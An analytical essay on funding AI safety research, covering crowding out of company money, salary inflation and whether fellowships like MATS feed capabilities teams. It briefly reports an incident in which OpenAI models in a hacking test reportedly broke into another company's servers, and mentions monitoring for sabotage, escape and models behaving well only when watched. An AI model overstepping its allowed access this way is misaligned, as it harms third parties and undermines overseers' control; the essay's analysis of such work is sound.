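Companies may also lack people with the right ideas. OpenAI accepts that labs have no advantage over outsiders in many kinds of useful research. It thinks labs are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and it wants independent researchers to explore theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans. OpenAI said this while announcing a grant to independent researchers, so it had a reason to compliment them. But this division of work is plausible, and if it holds, a donor who pays for theory is less likely to displace company money than one who pays for large experiments.

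Timing also matters, because a company that becomes worried about safety cannot buy years of research in a month. Redwood Research, one of Coefficient Giving's large grantees, had worked on AI control well before the Hugging Face incident. When OpenAI wanted an outside assessment of what its models had done, it turned to Redwood and to METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do and how they behave. Earlier grants had helped keep at least one of these groups ready. OpenAI's interest may make further grants for similar work less necessary, but it doesn't mean the earlier ones were wasted.

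Outsiders can also publish things that a company would rather not. OpenAI and the two nonprofits released separate reports on the incident. Mowshowitz found the nonprofits' report far more alarming and complains that OpenAI's, unlike theirs, quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. Even a company that spent heavily on its own investigation would struggle to produce a convincing substitute, because readers would wonder what it had left out. But METR and Redwood could do the work only because OpenAI gave them access, and a company that expects an embarrassing report may not invite the same people again.

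### Which work companies would pay for

Companies are most likely to fund work that makes their products more reliable or harder to misuse. Customers notice when a product makes mistakes, and a company may be liable when somebody uses its product to commit a crime. OpenAI already had filters against dangerous cyber requests in its public products when the Hugging Face incident happened. Its protections were weaker in internal testing, where no customers would complain. Donors interested in this sort of work will probably add more by funding research on how companies should protect systems that the public never sees, though OpenAI's new monitoring suggests that this gap is closing too.

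Companies pay for a good deal of model testing too. The hacking test that went wrong was OpenAI's own, and its results help the company decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Governments also pay for tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, says in *The Alignment Project* that it has recruited more than 100 technical staff. A donor who pays for another general test of hacking skills is competing with a rich company and a well-funded government team. A test for something companies are less eager to find, such as a model behaving well only when it thinks someone is watching, may be less likely to duplicate their work.

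Alignment research varies more. Companies need models that follow instructions, so they have good reason to pay for methods that improve today's models. They have less reason to fund theory that may not be useful for years. The Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK AI Security Institute, has supported both kinds. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one project led by economists at Yale and MIT, who are using the theory of incentives and information to design rules for AI systems. An AI company probably wouldn't hire them for this. In another project, Stanford researchers are testing an algorithm that could make the results of AI training easier to predict. They will also test whether a technical change speeds up training and improves performance, and a company might well have paid for that part itself.

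AI companies sometimes want outside evaluation, as OpenAI's use of METR and Redwood shows, and they can provide access, staff time and computing power. But an evaluator paid by the company it evaluates isn't independent, so somebody else has to pay if the public is to trust evaluators when the results are bad for the company. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between frontier labs, Manifund reports. Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million of it, and he would have little reason to offer so much if he expected the labs to start inspecting one another anyway.

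Policy advocacy is the safety work least likely to be funded anyway, at least when the policy would restrict AI companies. A company might support a rule that it already follows, or one that would cost its rivals more, but it is unlikely to pay for a campaign to limit its own training runs and more likely to pay to oppose one. If advocacy grants lead companies to lobby harder, the grants will achieve less than they appear to, though the companies will also have less money for other things. This ranking is based mainly on companies' incentives, because there is no good measurement of how their lobbying responds to safety grants.

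The ranking will change over time. Companies had little commercial reason to monitor their own models for sabotage or escape when those models could barely finish a simple task. Now that models can break into another company's servers, companies have an obvious reason to do so. A lab might now produce within a few months, by itself, work that nobody else would have funded in 2022. A grantmaker who relies on past experience may therefore overestimate how much a new grant adds.

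### When companies and governments join in

If companies and governments respond to safety philanthropy by adding their own money, the equilibrium argument is at best incomplete. Several recent funds and pledges appear to be examples of this response.

| Fund or pledge | Announced | Size | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | over $10 million | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic backers |
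| Alignment Project | July 2025 | over £27 million, or about $36 million | governments, companies and philanthropists |
| Call for research on multi-agent safety | June 2026 | up to $10 million | Google DeepMind, Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and a British research agency |
| Nvidia's pledge to UK researchers | October 2026 | computing power valued at $250 million over five years | Nvidia |

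The Alignment Project provides the best evidence. It began with just over £15 million from a group that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and several public bodies. Another £12 million came later, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, an Australian government institute and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund were among the other new backers. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications, asked for 101 full proposals and funded 60 projects. At the average of £450,000 per project, OpenAI's contribution paid for about 12.

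OpenAI said its grant let the fund support more vetted projects, and did not create a new programme or influence the selection. The early backers had therefore made it easy for OpenAI to give money outside the company. Without them, OpenAI would have had to find reviewers and judge hundreds of proposals, or give nothing.

Some of the £12 million was probably not new to the field. The Tactical Opportunities Fund would presumably have given its share to other safety groups, and OpenAI may have taken its contribution from an existing research budget. The backers have not published enough about their individual contributions to show how much was new.

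The government's commitment also looks less steady than it did at first. When the institute announced the 60 grants, it expected to open another round in the summer. It now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely on its programme page, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, says that alignment research builds public trust in technology that is changing public services and creating jobs. If ministers value the research partly for that reason, their interest may come and go.

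The joint call described in Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) is smaller, offering up to $10 million for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents interact. Individual grants can reach $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The research covers agents built by different organisations, so no one company would get all the benefit of making them safer together. A company working alone would therefore tend to spend too little on it, so sharing the cost makes sense.

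Nvidia's pledge is much larger. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that it is worth $50 million a year to British academic labs. But the pledge is for computing power, not cash. Nvidia makes the chips, so the pledge may cost it considerably less than $250 million, and the labs will still need to find money for salaries. If they can't, some of the computing power may go unused, while other donors' grants for researchers could become more valuable.

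It is also hard to say what prompted the pledge. trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), a report from the Austrian news agency APA, places the pledge in the context of months of public debate about cyberattacks by AI agents. The same debate may have encouraged Mercor, a company that supplies expert work to AI labs, to set up a $5 million safety fund in September. Manifund lists escape from test environments among the topics the fund will support. If the attacks prompted these commitments, they are evidence that failures increase company spending, but little evidence about whether philanthropy does.

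In one case, philanthropic and public money came before corporate support. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was among the first groups to receive a grant from the British Alignment Project. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia was donating computing power for the same research, which aims to build an AI system that is safe by design. The earlier grant may have reassured Nvidia, but Bengio is one of the most famous researchers in AI, and Nvidia would have known of him without it.

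The AI Safety Fund shows that companies can also stop contributing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set it up in October 2023 with money from its four founding companies and from philanthropists including Tallinn, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund has made two rounds of grants and will spend its remaining money on narrowly defined projects. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. Its backers do not seem to have added money, even though the industry's spending on AI has risen greatly since 2023. The organisation that first managed the fund also closed, which probably hurt the fund.

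However, all four companies have since supported other safety research. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the Alignment Project, and Google backed the multi-agent call. Together, those two programmes are worth more than four times as much as the AI Safety Fund was at its launch, although governments and philanthropists pay for part of them. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, has contributed to all three, so adding up the backers at each launch overstates the number of donors.

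## How much of the money turns into higher pay?

More money for AI safety produces more safety work only if there are people to do it. When researchers are scarce, employers with bigger budgets compete for the same staff, and some of the money goes toward raising salaries. Coefficient Giving thinks the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, so this could happen even when a grant doesn't displace other funding.

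### Spending, people and pay

Spending on researchers equals the number of researchers times their average pay. Imagine a field that employs 100 researchers at $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million. Donors raise this by 20 per cent, to $24 million, but the number of researchers rises by only 8 per cent. Average pay then rises by 11 per cent, to about $222,000. Of the extra $4 million, $2.2 million goes to the 100 existing researchers and $1.8 million to the eight new ones. The extra money would have paid for 20 new researchers at the old average pay.

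Economists describe this with the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage rise in the number of workers when pay rises by 1 per cent. In the example it is about 0.7. For small increases in spending, existing staff get 1/(1 + elasticity) of the extra money. That is all of it if the elasticity is zero, half if it is 1 and a quarter if it is 3.

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, treats this as a separate problem from crowding out. Even if a subsidy displaces no private money, it adds no research when the number of scientists is fixed. The company that receives the subsidy may not notice, because it can hire scientists from other companies, which then have fewer. Similarly, every safety group with a new grant could truthfully report hiring more people even if the field stayed the same size.

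### What defence money did to scientists' pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used data from 1968 to 1994 to compare changes in US government research spending with the wages of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey. Government spending raised wages significantly, most of all in professions close to defence. Between 1980 and 1984, for example, federal research spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of the economy. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 per cent.

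Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research money achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because they count higher wages as more research. If an estimate is 50 per cent too high, the true effect is two-thirds of it, so the range implies that higher pay absorbs 23 to 33 per cent of the estimated benefit. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary on federal research spending, says Goolsbee found that most of the money went into salaries, which is a much stronger finding than these figures suggest.

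Pay also rises at companies that receive no government money. If engineers' pay rises by 5 per cent, an aircraft maker with a fixed research budget and no federal contracts can afford about 5 per cent fewer of them. The company does less research without cutting its budget, so a study that measured only private spending would miss the loss.

However, pay rose only a little in the 2019 version of Moretti and colleagues' defence study. That study covered many countries, while Goolsbee looked at one, and Romer describes Goolsbee's wage effects as short-run. Over time, higher pay can bring in students and immigrants.

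### The doubling of the NIH budget

The NIH budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, then stopped growing. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) calculate that this was a rise of 76 per cent after adjusting for general inflation and 66 per cent after adjusting for inflation in the cost of biomedical research. The small gap between these figures suggests that research-specific price rises absorbed only a small part of the extra money.

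Much of the rest paid for postdocs, researchers with doctorates who work on temporary contracts in a senior scientist's laboratory. Their number rose rapidly, while the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. Many of the new postdocs came from abroad, and about half of the foreign-born ones had also trained abroad. Immigration made the supply of junior staff fairly elastic. Even so, Freeman and Van Reenen struggled to find clear evidence that the doubling had raised scientific output.

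The growth then stopped, and by 2007 the budget was 6.6 per cent lower than in 2004 after adjusting for general inflation. By then, the people who had trained during the boom were applying for their own grants. Among researchers who had never held an NIH grant, the success rate for applications fell from 20.5 per cent in 2003 to 14.7 per cent in 2006. Scientists responded by applying more often, which took time away from research and overloaded the reviewers. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s had gone on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the larger number in the 2000s could expect an academic research post.

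Some of young scientists' problems began before the doubling. The average age at which scientists won their first major NIH grant rose from 35 in 1970 to nearly 43 in 2005. But the NIH did not use the extra money to reverse the trend.

A surge is hard on newcomers because openings fall sharply when growth stops. In a simple model, a field has 1,000 researchers and 5 per cent leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. If it grows by 200 a year for five years, it needs 250 recruits in the first year and 290 in the fifth. Once it stops growing, it needs only 100 a year. Openings fall by about two-thirds in a single year, although nobody has cut the budget. AI safety is growing now, and a training programme that matches today's hiring would train far too many people when growth slows.

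Fast growth also causes more disruption for each person added. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that the disruption from building laboratories rises more than proportionately with the number built at once. If it rises with the square of the number, adding 100 researchers in one year causes five times as much disruption as adding 20 a year for five years. This favors slow growth, assuming the work is worth about as much in five years as it is now. If AI transforms society before then, a slower expansion will finish too late. Freeman and Van Reenen also suggest adding money to each grant for a reserve that would carry researchers through a slowdown. Safety donors could fund such reserves without expanding more slowly.

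### Paying for supply

To address scarcity, Romer proposed paying for more scientists instead of subsidising the companies that wanted to hire them. Romer thought US innovation policy had subsidised demand for two decades and assumed that universities would respond, but often they didn't. Students also can't respond to higher pay if they don't know what a career pays. When Romer's research assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering for information, none sent figures on their graduates' pay, while seven of ten business schools included such figures in their first reply.

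Romer proposed three programmes:

- Grants of around $1 billion a year would reward universities for producing more science and engineering graduates, at roughly $10,000 for each additional degree.
- National tests would check that universities did not lower their standards to earn the money.
- Fellowships worth $20,000 a year for three years would let students choose their own graduate training, at a cost of another $1 billion a year.

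The government would offer the fellowships to a random selection of promising school leavers, so that it could later compare them with similar students who received no offer.

Field-building grants in AI safety already do some of this. They mostly retrain adults who already know some machine learning, mathematics or policy, so they work much faster than Romer's scheme, under which a school leaver would need about seven years to finish training. A donor who funds both training and research pushes pay up less than one who funds only research, as long as enough trainees stay in safety work. But employers compete hardest for people with ten years' experience of leading research, and a course lasting a few months cannot produce them.

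### What safety groups now pay

The $160 million grant that Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution tests how much a safety group can achieve by paying well. Of that, $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Resolution describes its pay as well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it won't match the shares that frontier labs offer. Its September 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, gives a salary for each of five levels of seniority. Capable researchers usually join at one of the two lowest levels.

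| Employer | Post | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of Intelligence | Research scientist | $100,000–250,000 |
| Resolution | Research scientist, two lowest levels | $236,000 or $346,000 |
| Resolution | Research scientist, three highest levels | $451,000, $670,000 or $930,000 |
| METR | Research staff | $250,000–450,000 |
| OpenAI | Alignment researcher | $250,000–445,000, plus shares |

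Salaries differ widely among nonprofits. The midpoint of the range in Principles of Intelligence's *Research Scientist* advertisement is $175,000, so $10 million covers 57 researchers' salaries for a year, compared with 29 at Resolution's second level. METR says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are competitive with those of top AI labs. It does advertise almost the same range as OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*, and it is open to paying exceptional people much more.

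The gap is much wider when pay includes company shares. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates that most frontier lab researchers earn around $1 million a year in total, and a few stars more than $30 million. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher, which is over one and a half times the whole Resolution grant.

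Epoch AI argues that such gaps in pay do not require equally large gaps in ability. Employers will pay a lot for a small advantage if one person's work reaches a huge market and two slightly worse people can't replace it. Something similar may hold in alignment theory, where one good idea could help every lab while ten mediocre ones help none. A high salary for an exceptional theorist may therefore be good value. But if two safety groups bid against each other for the same theorist, their donors pay more without adding a theorist to the field.

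### Where the new staff come from

Higher pay helps most clearly when it draws a researcher from a capabilities team into safety work. The safety field gains one person, and the lab loses one until it finds a replacement. Goolsbee described crowding out as a cost of defence spending, but here it would be a benefit, because the employer losing staff would be doing the work that worries safety donors.

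Hiring from another safety group adds much less to total safety effort, unless the researcher works better in the new job. Resolution's founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, another alignment research group. The institute's team had run the Alignment Project, and their departures may partly explain why a similar programme is unlikely this year. Even the conditional $52 million might not lead Resolution to hire from outside the safety field, since a researcher from another safety group can count towards hiring success as much as one from a capabilities team.

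The other groups may also have to raise pay to keep their staff. If they employ 900 researchers at an average of $200,000 and have to pay them 10 per cent more, the extra cost is $18 million a year. That is more than the salaries of 50 new Resolution researchers at $346,000 each. These numbers are made up, but they show that a new employer can add large costs to a field that never appear in the employer's own accounts. Coefficient Giving would pay a large share of the extra cost because it funds much of the field.

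The share of new safety money that goes into higher pay depends on how large the safety field is relative to the pool it hires from. If 50 of a fixed total of 1,000 researchers work in safety, and other employers cut their research staff by 0.5 per cent when pay rises by 1 per cent, then a 1 per cent rise would free about five people from the other 950. The safety field could grow by nearly 10 per cent, and only about a tenth of the new money would go into higher pay for existing staff. If 500 of the 1,000 worked in safety, the same rise would free two or three people, the field would grow by 0.5 per cent, and about two-thirds of the money would go into higher pay.

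AI safety funding probably buys more work in some roles and mostly raises pay in others. Groups that need good machine-learning engineers hire from a large pool and employ only a small share of it, so most of their money should buy more work. Few people have led alignment research for years, and most of them already work on safety, so extra money for them will mainly raise their pay. Nobody appears to have measured how much the supply of labor in either group responds to pay.

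A small employer in a large pool must still pay something close to the going rate. A lab researcher on $1 million would have to take a cut of about 83 per cent to earn $175,000, or 65 per cent to earn $346,000. Romer cites research by Stern showing that people with doctorates will give up substantial income to keep doing science. Some people who care about safety might accept the 65 per cent cut but not the larger one, and for them a generous salary adds effort. But a group that pays everybody enough to attract the most reluctant recruit also gives a raise to those who would have come for $175,000.

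### Computing power and AI research agents

Money can also buy things other than people's time. Salaries made up most research spending in the period Goolsbee studied, and equipment was 5 to 7 per cent of university research budgets. AI safety groups spend heavily on computing power, and their purchases are too small to affect its price. If half of a grant goes on computing and a third of the other half goes to higher pay, higher pay absorbs only a sixth of the grant. Romer noted that a government that mainly wants more equipment should pay for equipment directly, and a safety donor can do the same. But adding computing power without enough researchers to use it soon brings diminishing returns.

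AI agents could change this by doing some of the researchers' work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents try to fix ten known faults in smaller models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents all ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, tested it and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

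For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of these faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the computers that train the models, while one researcher's eight hours would cost $1,200.

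Chen and colleagues think this shows that agents can produce promising methods on a scale that people can't match. They do not treat it as a direct contest, because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Giving the agents human ideas to start from made no difference to the results. In another test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

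For work like this, the supply of labour is close to unlimited at a fixed price, so hardly any extra money would go into higher pay. The agents could do it because public tests already existed for every fault, which let them measure their progress. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research where nobody can easily check the answer, and that some harder faults may appear only when a model works on a task for days. Observing such faults reliably could take many long runs, so alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. AI companies also have good reason to pay for making a current model less deceptive on a known test. So agents do the most to relieve the shortage of researchers in work that is least likely to need a donor's money.

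Agents seem weaker at choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The best model scored 69 per cent when the two proposals addressed different questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers went on to publish. Expert reviewers who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success.

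Baig and colleagues think future models could judge proposals as well as people do. Until then, agents could push up pay for the people who have that judgment. A project might spend $200,000 a year on a senior researcher who chooses the questions and checks the answers, and $800,000 on staff who run the experiments. If agents can run the experiments for $40,000, the project costs $240,000, and the original $1 million would cover four projects. But four projects need four senior researchers. If only one is available, donors with money left over will compete to hire that person.

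## Do safety programmes add safety researchers or supply capabilities teams?

Field-building grants can ease a shortage of safety researchers by training more of them, but the same training prepares people for well-paid jobs at companies that build more powerful AI. The Coefficient Giving team that funds this work gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its grantees include BlueDot Impact, many university groups and MATS, a fellowship that trains safety researchers. Career data suggest that most people who complete the main fellowships go into safety work, but the data are much weaker evidence about how many would have done so without them.

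### From a first course to a job

A typical route into the field begins with a book, an online article or a university reading group. The newcomer may then take an introductory course and apply for a fellowship, which pays people to do a research project with an experienced mentor. MATS, one such fellowship, advertised a 12-week programme for summer 2026 in Berkeley, London or online, with housing, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. About three-quarters of its fellows stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

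Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and machine learning, began safety research with a Long-Term Future Fund grant in 2022 and joined MATS in early 2023. He then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In MATS's advertisement, he says Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without the programme.

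People can leave for capabilities work at any stage. A student may finish an introductory course more excited by AI than worried about it. A fellow who has learned to train and test language models has skills that a lab's product teams also want. Someone on a lab's safety team can move to another team without changing employer, and someone who can't find a safety job may take whatever AI job is on offer.

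Safety jobs were scarce for at least one recent group. MATS reported on 18 scholars about five months after its spring 2024 extension. Eleven worked full-time on AI safety, but only one had a job at a technical safety organisation. Six did independent research, four were in PhD programmes, one was in industry outside safety and three had no job. If projects now outnumber people, as Coefficient Giving thinks, jobs may have become easier to find, at least for people with experience.

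Some people do another fellowship instead of moving on. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships that might lead directly to a job. About 12 per cent had done another fellowship before, and 11 per cent did another afterwards. Clay thinks this is inefficient, though a second fellowship may give a slower learner six months of training instead of three.

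### What led people into the field

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people who worked on reducing global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so later. Respondents included AI lab employees, staff of technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. In one question, Coefficient Giving asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list.

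In 2023, 60 per cent of the 329 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's field-building team was funding.

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk | 37 | 11% |
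| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

MATS had trained few people by then, so its low score is not surprising. The results also suggest that people often decide to enter the field well before a fellowship, when they join a student group or read about careers. The surveys also covered other catastrophic risks, so the percentages do not describe AI safety alone.

A bigger limitation is that Coefficient Giving surveyed only people who had entered the field or come close to it. Assessing a university group's effect would also require surveying the members who lost interest or took capabilities jobs. If 100 people join a group and ten become safety researchers, all ten may name the group as an important influence, but their answers would be the same whether or not another 30 members had taken capabilities jobs.

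A programme may also have been an important influence on someone without changing whether they went into safety work. People who already worry about AI are more likely to join a safety group, and some would have entered the field anyway. Asking them what they would otherwise have done helps only a little, because they have to guess, and gratitude to a programme that gave them friends and a career may bias their answers.

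Credit is hard to divide even when people answer accurately. Suppose a researcher would have ended up in a different career if any one of a university group, a travel grant or a fellowship had been missing. The organisations that provided them can each truthfully claim to have made the difference, so a funder that added up its grantees' claims would count three researchers when the field had gained one.

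In a 2024 MATS survey of its alumni, 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, though "possibly" could mean only a small chance. One in ten said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. One respondent said they probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70 per cent sure that this was good.

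### Where alumni go

In the same survey, alumni of the first four programmes, which ended in summer 2023, reported their current work. Of the 72 who replied in time, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or control and 29 per cent were doing independent alignment research. One person (1.4 per cent) gave capabilities as their current work, compared with 56 people in the first two groups combined.

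Two more alumni who worked on capabilities replied too late for the main results. Including them would raise the share to 4.1 per cent. MATS reported that two of the three capabilities alumni in the main results described jobs at Anthropic, at least one in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. The third described start-ups meant to boost AI safety, so the capabilities label is uncertain in that case.

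The 72 respondents were 46 per cent of the alumni, so about 85 people did not reply. Alumni who left for capabilities work may have been less interested in answering a safety programme's survey. In a 2026 online discussion about field-building, a member of MATS's team gave a much lower ratio of 8 alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities. That figure was based on records that follow alumni over time, which do not appear to be public. MATS had said after the 2024 survey that it was looking up where each alumnus worked and would publish the results separately.

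The two ratios can both be right. If half of the 85 people who didn't reply worked in safety and 11 worked in capabilities, the whole group would have had about 98 people in safety and 12 in capabilities, or roughly 8 to 1. The lower ratio is probably better because it doesn't depend on who chose to answer. Later surveys, like the first, depend on who replied. MATS received 123 replies to its alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025, when more than 450 people had been through the programme.

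MATS says that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Given the 8 to 1 ratio of safety to capabilities work, about 10 per cent work on capabilities and another 10 per cent do something else or are untraced. For the 446 fellows MATS counted when it advertised the summer 2026 programme, that would be about 357 in safety, 45 in capabilities and 45 others. If all the others worked on capabilities, the ratio would fall to 4 to 1.

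Clay's dataset gives similar results for a wider set of fellowships.

| Evidence | People covered | In safety | In capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 | 78% | 1.4% | 56 to 1 |
| MATS career records, 2026 | not stated | not stated | not stated | 8 to 1 |
| Clay's profiles | 647 | about 80% | about 4.5% | about 18 to 1 |

Clay's figure of 4.5 per cent, or about 30 people, includes only those at frontier labs who were not explicitly on safety teams. It leaves out people doing capabilities work at smaller companies and may include lab staff who have little to do with building models. Clay produced these results quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and describes them as a rough indication. A third of the profiles belong to MATS alumni, so the dataset is not a fully independent check on MATS's figures.

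All these counts treat work on a lab's safety team as safety work. MATS said that alumni in such jobs generally chose alignment or control in the survey, and that some also chose capabilities. When recruiting for a later programme, MATS listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the employers of its alumni in "AI safety/security". Anyone who thinks lab safety teams mainly help the labs would want a separate figure for them, but neither MATS nor Clay has published one.

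### Why a small field gains more from one person

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, around 600 of them in technical research. The number has probably grown since then, along with the funding. Clay's sample alone implies that more than 500 people from nine fellowships were working in the field, and many safety researchers never did a fellowship.

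Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so each new researcher adds proportionally more to the safety field. For example, if a programme sent 80 people into a safety field of 1,000 and 10 into a capabilities field of 10,000, the safety field would grow by 8 per cent and the capabilities field by 0.1 per cent.

This gives one way to estimate the break-even ratio. If a 1 per cent larger safety field does as much good as a 1 per cent larger capabilities field does harm, then one more safety researcher makes up for

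*capabilities researchers ÷ safety researchers*

With 10,000 people working on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, the ratio is 10 to 1. If the capabilities field had 100,000 people, the ratio would be 100 to 1. The answer therefore depends on who counts as a capabilities worker. An engineer who works on faster video generation adds to the headcount but may do little to bring dangerous systems closer.

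Kidd, who helps to lead MATS, used this kind of reasoning in 2023 to reach a ratio of between 5 and 10. Kidd assumed that most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation, and that safety still has more easy discoveries left. In the 2026 discussion, the MATS team member who gave the 8 to 1 career ratio thought the break-even ratio was probably nearer 100, though 10 was not crazy.

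Here is what these estimates imply for a programme with 80 alumni in safety and 10 in capabilities.

| Break-even ratio | Capabilities researchers that the 80 can offset | Actual number in capabilities | Share in capabilities at which harm cancels benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 10 | 83% |
| 10 | 800 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 8,000 | 10 | 99% |

At an 8 to 1 split, the programme is worthwhile unless a capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. The programme would clearly be worthwhile at any of these ratios of good to harm even if the split were 4 to 1 or 1 to 1, so the exact career figures matter less than they seem to. But the ratios are guesses by people who run a training programme, and none comes with a calculation that an outsider could check.

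Comparing percentages is also a problem because safety research may have to reach a certain point before dangerous AI arrives, and growing faster than the capabilities field doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose dangerous AI takes 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work and 10,000 people are working on it. It will arrive in ten years. If safety needs 10,000 researcher-years and has 1,000 people, it will also be ready in ten years. Adding 80 people to safety and 10 to capabilities makes safety ready after 9.3 years and barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

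Now suppose that safety needs 50,000 researcher-years. The same programme cuts the time needed from 50 years to 46, which is still far too late, and makes dangerous AI arrive a few days sooner. Training more people then does no good unless some of them help slow AI down or find a faster way to make it safe. The share argument works best if partial progress on safety reduces risk, which it may do by helping companies notice problems or giving governments reason to act.

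The value of a new researcher could also fall as AI does more of the work. One participant in the 2026 discussion guessed that half the people who start serious safety work in the next year would always lag behind AI systems at research. Others replied that newcomers can become useful in less than a year and that much of their value comes from work outside research, such as policy and communication. If AI replaces junior researchers in both safety and capabilities, each newcomer to capabilities will also do less harm, so the ratio may not change much.

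### What they would otherwise have done

The 8 to 1 ratio measures where alumni ended up, but not how much a grant changed where they work. Kidd thought in 2023 that most scholars would have worked in AI without the programme. The typical scholar was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10 per cent were undergraduates. Kidd has also described the realistic alternative to the programme as applying for funding and moving to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor. This suggests that many scholars would have tried to do safety research anyway, with less support.

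These two alternatives lead to very different results. In each row of the table, 80 of the same 100 people end up in safety, 10 in capabilities and 10 elsewhere. The numbers for what they would otherwise have done are invented.

| Without the programme | In safety | In capabilities | Elsewhere | Change in safety | Change in capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ordinary AI careers | 30 | 50 | 20 | +50 | −40 |
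| Mostly safety work with less support | 75 | 5 | 20 | +5 | +5 |
| The same safety work, fewer AI jobs | 80 | 2 | 18 | 0 | +8 |

In the first case, the programme enlarges the safety field and takes people away from capabilities, so it is worthwhile at any break-even ratio. In the second, it sends as many extra people to capabilities as to safety and is worthwhile if the ratio is above 1. In the third, it does harm at any ratio, unless it makes the 80 safety researchers better at their jobs. Career data alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

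MATS has tried to recruit people who would stay in safety. In 2023 it advertised mainly through safety groups, expected applicants to know the basic arguments already and paid much less than an industry internship. In the later survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. These barriers keep out people who only want a route into a lab, but they also favour people already on their way into safety work. A programme that recruits mathematicians who have never thought about AI risk may lose more of them to capabilities work but still add more people to the safety field.

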